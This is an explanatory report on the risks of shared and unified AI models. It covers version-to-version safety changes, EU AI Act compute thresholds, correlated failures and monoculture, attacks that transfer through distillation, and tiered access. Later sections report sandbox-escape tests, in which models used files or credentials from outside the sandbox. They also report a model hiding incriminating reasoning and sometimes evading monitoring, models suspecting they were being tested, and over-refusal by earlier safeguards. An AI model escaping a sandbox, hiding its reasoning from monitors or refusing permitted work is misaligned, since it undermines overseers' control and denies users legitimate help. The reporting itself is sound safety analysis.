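Test results apply only to the version of a model that was tested. Retraining a fully shared network to improve its speech could change the results for all 49 combinations. If the developer of a pipeline with the same inputs and outputs replaced just the speech recogniser, only the 28 combinations with speech input would need new tests, because a different recogniser can send the language model different words. Late fusion can also avoid some retesting, since a frozen language model gives the same answers to text after a developer attaches a new encoder.

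Gemini 3.8 Flash is a documented example of an update with uneven effects. Google DeepMind compared it with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model it builds on:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 3.7 Flash | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text | −0.4 points | Better |
| Safety violations, several languages | +5.4 points | Worse |
| Safety violations, images | 0.0 points | Unchanged |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 points | Worse |

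A developer that repeated only the text and image tests would have missed the largest change. Google DeepMind's reviewers found that the flagged answers were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so the real decline may be smaller than 5.4 points.

The safety decline in an earlier update had a more general cause. All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash and followed instructions better, including instructions that led to problematic content. Google blamed false positives for part of the decline but acknowledged that the model sometimes broke its content rules when users explicitly asked it to. Safety results can also move in different directions for different modalities. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists changes of +0.10% for text and −0.33% for images from the previous Pro model, though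 differences this small could be noise.

These cases show that safety can change unevenly between versions, but Google changed many things at once each time, so they are not evidence that training one modality damaged another. The experiment on faces, where the damage appeared mainly on image questions, is better evidence that a developer needs to retest every modality.

Small declines can also accumulate without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind's cards give the change from an earlier model instead of the actual failure rate. Readers can't add up these changes over several releases because, as the company warns, it keeps improving its tests, so results from different cards aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind also uses evidence from earlier releases to assess dangerous capabilities. It concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach the company's critical levels because 3.7 Flash had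 not reached them and the new model had no meaningful new capabilities in those areas.

OpenAI compared Images 2.5 with Images 2.0 on the same prompts, which makes changes easier to detect. Its statistical test, called McNemar's test, uses only the prompts on which the two versions had different outcomes. If the new version fails on $b$ prompts that the old one passed, and there are no changes in the other direction, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance is

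$$P = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^b$$

With five new failures $P$ is 0.063, and with six it is 0.031. OpenAI used the usual cutoff of 0.05, so a decline had to produce at least six new failures to count as statistically significant. In the wrongdoing group, Sunburst's rate of harmful pictures rose from 2.45% to 2.86%, which fits one extra picture in a set of 245. This could easily be chance, as OpenAI says. But six extra failures would raise the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points in that group and by 15 points in a set of 39 prompts, so a fairly serious decline in a small group could go undetected.

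### What the EU counts as one model

A regulator that requires evaluations has to define what developers must evaluate. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, and the European Commission released guidelines in July 2025 on how to recognise one. As of April 2026, the Commission's *General FAQ* gave two conditions. The developer must have used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

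The Commission's working paper had proposed a lower threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that paper with the final text. The final threshold is typical of the compute used to train a model with a billion weights on a large dataset. Khandelwal and colleagues' largest training run used about a fortieth of that, and many experimental unified models therefore fall below the threshold.

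A model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the definition if it lacks "significant generality", and a smaller model can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't define "significant generality" but give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to count. AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, considers this exception probably the most important part of the guidelines. It could cover a dedicated speech recogniser, which generates text but does only one job. A music generator doesn't produce any of the listed outputs.

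A unified model is much less likely to fall below the compute threshold than a specialist model. Suppose a company trains a language model, an image generator and a video generator with $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each, and none of them exceeds the threshold. One unified model trained with the same total would use $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and exceed it, even if a pipeline of the three specialists could do everything the unified model does.

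The same thing can happen at $10^{25}$ FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. If three specialists were trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP each, a unified model trained with their combined total would exceed this threshold, although each specialist would stay below it. The provider of a model above the threshold must evaluate it with standardised protocols, carry out adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

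The compute test therefore brings unified models under closer supervision, which makes sense if combining abilities in one network creates new risks. But it is a poor guide to how much testing a model needs, because the indicative criterion depends on what a model can generate and not on what it can take in. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra both generate only text, yet one has 15 combinations to test and the other three. The Commission's summary of the duties doesn't specify how many of a model's modalities the evaluations must cover.

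The rule for modified models has a similar weakness. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its own changes. If the original took $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a company could use almost $10^{24}$ to teach it to generate images without taking on a provider's duties. Yet the experiments with harmless recordings showed that far less training can weaken a model's refusals.

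The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act may also help customers find out what they are buying. Providers must give companies that build on their models up-to-date information about architecture, accepted inputs and possible outputs, though open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold can be exempt. A company building on Gemini Omni could therefore receive architectural details that Google hasn't published, but the Commission's summary doesn't make clear whether those details would have to include which weights Omni shares with other models.

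## What happens when many products depend on one model

Suppose three products each fail on 5% of inputs. If they run on three models whose failures are unrelated, all three fail on the same input with probability $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. If they run on one model and use it in the same way, they fail on the same inputs, so all three fail together 5% of the time. Over a million inputs, the shared model would produce about 50,000 joint failures, compared with about 125 for the separate models.

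Suppose three products each fail on 5% of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least one product fails on 14.3% of inputs ($1-0.95^3$). If they share a model and fail on the same inputs, that figure is only 5%. Sharing therefore helps when a task needs all three products to work, but it hurts when people rely on one product to make up for another's mistake, as a patient does when seeking a second opinion.

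Real systems fall between these extremes, since developers train on much of the same data and some inputs are hard for every model. As a simple description, suppose the products succeed or fail as one on a share $\rho$ of inputs, and independently on the rest. If each fails at rate $p$, then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)\,p^3$$

In this set-up, $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two products' failures. *Picking on the Same Person* offers a way to compare such cases by dividing the rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent.

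| Correlation | All three fail together | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.062% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.51% | 41 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 200 |
| 1 | 5% | 400 |

A correlation of only 0.01 between failures makes joint failures five times as common as they would be if the failures were independent. A company that buys from three suppliers therefore can't assume that its joint failure rate will be close to 0.0125%.

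When many products share a model, faults become concentrated. Dangerous capability can also become concentrated in one set of weights, and control in the few firms that own such weights. These kinds of concentration don't always occur together. For example, an openly released model could spread one fault through thousands of products that no single firm controls.

### Why a more accurate shared model can lower quality

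Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock. The usual argument against monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants. It implies that a shared algorithm does well in normal conditions and badly after a shock.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or it can use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, whichever firm chooses second gets the second name on that list, and it has no independent evaluator who might have spotted someone the algorithm ranked too low.

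If the algorithm were no more accurate than people, a firm whose rival used it would prefer its own evaluator. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, it is indifferent, and there

$$\underbrace{U_A + U_{AA}}_{\text{both use the algorithm}} = U_H + U_{AH} \;<\; \underbrace{U_H + U_{HH}}_{\text{both use people}}$$

$U_A$ and $U_H$ are the expected values of the first person hired, using the algorithm or a human evaluator. The terms with two letters give the expected value of the second person hired, and the letters show what the first and second firms used, in that order. The equality expresses the indifference. The inequality holds because a rival with a better list is more likely to have already taken the best candidate. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than it is at the point of indifference, each firm gains by adopting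 it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

The theorem shows that this can happen, though not that it usually does, when ranking errors meet two conditions. An accurate enough algorithm still beats the human evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a different hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

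*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the language models' choices. The models agreed on the first day as strongly as the earlier theory predicts, but how long their agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

### How often models fail together

Sharing training data makes failures overlap more reliably than sharing a model does. For *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of small models on credit and census records. In some sets, every model learned from the same examples, while in others each model learned from a separate sample of the same records. Models that shared examples generally failed the same people more often. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so checking it alone would not have revealed the difference.

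The team got mixed results when it built models on a shared foundation model. On celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch overlapped more in their failures than models built on CLIP. On text, one method of adapting the language model RoBERTa changed less than 0.1% of its weights, yet the adapted models' failures overlapped about as much as when every weight was retrained. The proportion of weights two products share is therefore a poor guide to how often they fail together.

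A unified model complicates this further, because the products built on it receive different kinds of input. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5 the same questions as text and as pictures, its answers matched only about ten percentage points more often than they would have by chance. A typing assistant and a camera assistant built on the same weights may therefore fail on different requests, so the 5% in the opening example is a worst case for them.

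Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also tended to agree more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

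These figures measure how similar models' wrong answers are, but not how often models get the same question wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, even one question that all 37 failed would have been extraordinarily unlikely. Shared training isn't the only possible cause, since some of the 160 questions may be very hard or have wrong answers in the answer key.

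Buying several models and taking a majority vote helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote also counted the weakest models equally, which probably explains part of its low score.

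### What shared errors do to people

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection was an error.

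The results change when each firm can hire only one person. A single shared model gave firms worse hires than any other language-model arrangement, but the applicants who found jobs got ones higher on their own lists, because the favoured candidates had several offers to choose from. It also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who lack the time or money to do so. An applicant who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as one who sent only one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

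It isn't clear that monoculture is bad for applicants as a group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that it raises the risk of shutting people out altogether. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work on matching markets in which monoculture helps applicants find viable matches, but makes outcomes disproportionately more variable for people already at high risk. Even if applicants do better on average, some may still be rejected by every firm for the same mistaken reason.

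### Weaknesses that pass between models

Shared faults also save attackers work. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise every model in a group. The number ranges from 1, if one attack works on all the models, to the number of models in the group, if no two share a weakness.

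The researchers then trained the models in each group on outputs from the same "teacher" model, a process called distillation. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to compromise the whole group.

| Group | Before | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
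| Six models, mostly Qwen | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

After extra training, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of a group of ten small models fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals whatever the data, so some of the decline may reflect models that had become easier to attack individually, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. Two products can therefore share a weakness without sharing any weights, and a customer who switches supplier to avoid a flaw may find the same flaw in the new model.

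### One network, several levels of access

A general model can acquire dangerous skills along with useful ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had such a skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a broad goal.

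Astra is a general-purpose model that can write documents and read images as well as hack. Since late September it has also powered a line of always-on agents called "dots", which OpenAI (2026) describes in an appendix to the system card. The hacking skill soon appeared in a cheaper model too. TecAdmin reports that on 17 November, eleven weeks after the first Critical rating, OpenAI gave that rating to both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, which costs a quarter as much.

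Models can acquire dangerous skills that nobody set out to teach them. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models on one prediction task from gene therapy research without being explicitly trained for it. The company sees the result as promising for medicine but also as a warning, because similar skills could help someone design dangerous viruses. A company that uses a general model gets whatever the model has learned, whereas it could leave a protein model out of a pipeline of separate models.

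Developers have responded by giving users different access to the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes its two products as "the same underlying model". The table shows who can use each product.

| Product or programme | Who can use it | What limits risky use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anyone | Classifiers block most high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model answers instead |
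| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has verified | Fewer safeguards in the customer's field |
| Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.2 | Claude Enterprise customers, verified or not | The product is built for scanning code and tracking repairs |
| GPT-6 Astra | General release | Trained refusals, classifiers and stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers, then members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Selection of users |

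This arrangement can be fine-grained. In June, Anthropic planned to give some biologists the model with its biology safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards in place. To do the same with separate weights, it would have had to train a model that knew biology but not hacking.

The divisions are only as reliable as the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 8.5% for the classifiers and monitors to catch. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that works on nearly any request. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that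 they can be detected before anyone can use them at scale.

Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, roughly half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

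None of these customer tiers protects against a model that acts without authorisation while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI treats this as a separate route to serious harm. To guard against it, the company isolates and monitors the model and trains it to stay within its instructions.

### Theft and open release

Access tiers would not restrict someone who had copied the weights. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who stole the weights behind the public product would also have the restricted one. As with openly released weights, the copy would lack the developer's separate classifiers. The developer could not monitor requests to the stolen copy, close a user's account or correct a fault in the model.

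Someone who stole a fully unified model could gain the ability to write code, generate realistic images and produce a convincing voice all at once, whereas stealing one component of a pipeline would give them only one kind of ability. However, the developer of a unified model has fewer files to guard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints for Astra and similar models. These measures are sensible, but the overview doesn't give outsiders a way to estimate the chance of a theft.

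Unified models also make open release harder. A company with a pipeline of separate models could publish its speech recogniser and keep its most capable programming model private. A company with one unified network would first have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights. In a model like Tong and colleagues', whose experts specialise by modality, it might be possible to delete much of the ability to generate images. It would be much harder to delete hacking ability without damaging ordinary programming, because hacking isn't a separate modality and the two rely on much the same knowledge.

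The main commercial developers are not currently taking this risk with their best models. TecAdmin lists eight leading models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released in November 2026, and customers can't download any of them.

Distillation is a slower way around those restrictions, because a rival can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers without having its weights. Anthropic fears that this could spread near-frontier abilities without the safeguards, so Fable passes suspected attempts to an older model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' results suggest that such imitations might also share some of the original's weaknesses.

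### Control in a few firms

A shared model gives its owner power over many other businesses even when the model works perfectly. The clearest documented case followed the June 2026 launch of the first Fable and Mythos models, when Anthropic posted a notice that it was suspending access to both and apologised for the disruption. It later announced that both were available again. The word "suspending" suggests a decision rather than a breakdown, but customers would have lost access either way. Organisations using Mythos to protect critical software lost it at the same time as people using Fable for ordinary work.

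A provider's routine business decisions can affect many products at once. TecAdmin reports that Google scheduled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December 2026, and that OpenAI scheduled six older models, including GPT-5 and o3, to shut down on 11 December. Every product still using one of those six has to switch to another model by that date. If the products' makers all choose the recommended replacement, their products will also take on its faults at about the same time.

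The firms also decide who may use their models' dangerous abilities. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told the site that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He wants defenders everywhere to be able to check their own systems as fast as attackers can. A small hospital with old software needs such a tool as much as a bank does, but is less likely to get access.

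Anthropic consults the US government about widening access to Mythos, so the choice of who gets access isn't purely private, but the firms still have a commercial interest in it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it profits from the customers it selects.

### The case for a few closely watched models

The same concentration lets a developer fix a fault once for every product that uses the model. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems, and gave them tasks that mostly required escaping from it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Fable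 5.2 uses the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so customers of both products should benefit.

A few large developers have the resources to run checks that hundreds of small ones probably couldn't. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Outside testers also save effort when products share a model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, and much of what they learned applies to both.

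One strong model can remove faults from software that millions of people share. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which has worked with Anthropic on Firefox's security, told Help Net Security that each round with a newer Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. If every defender relied on it alone, they might all miss much the same bugs. An unnamed security firm reported that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. To judge whether a second scanner is worth paying for, a defender would need to know how many bugs other models find that Mythos misses.

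Monitoring works only if people can tell what a model is doing, and that has become harder. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, so these results show weaker monitoring rather than worse behaviour. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

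Developers often use one model to check another, but the check is weaker when both models make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders marked wrong answers as correct if they had made the same mistake. They were especially lenient with weaker models from their own company. A checking model from another company would be better, but it would still miss some errors because accurate models from different companies also tend to make the same ones.
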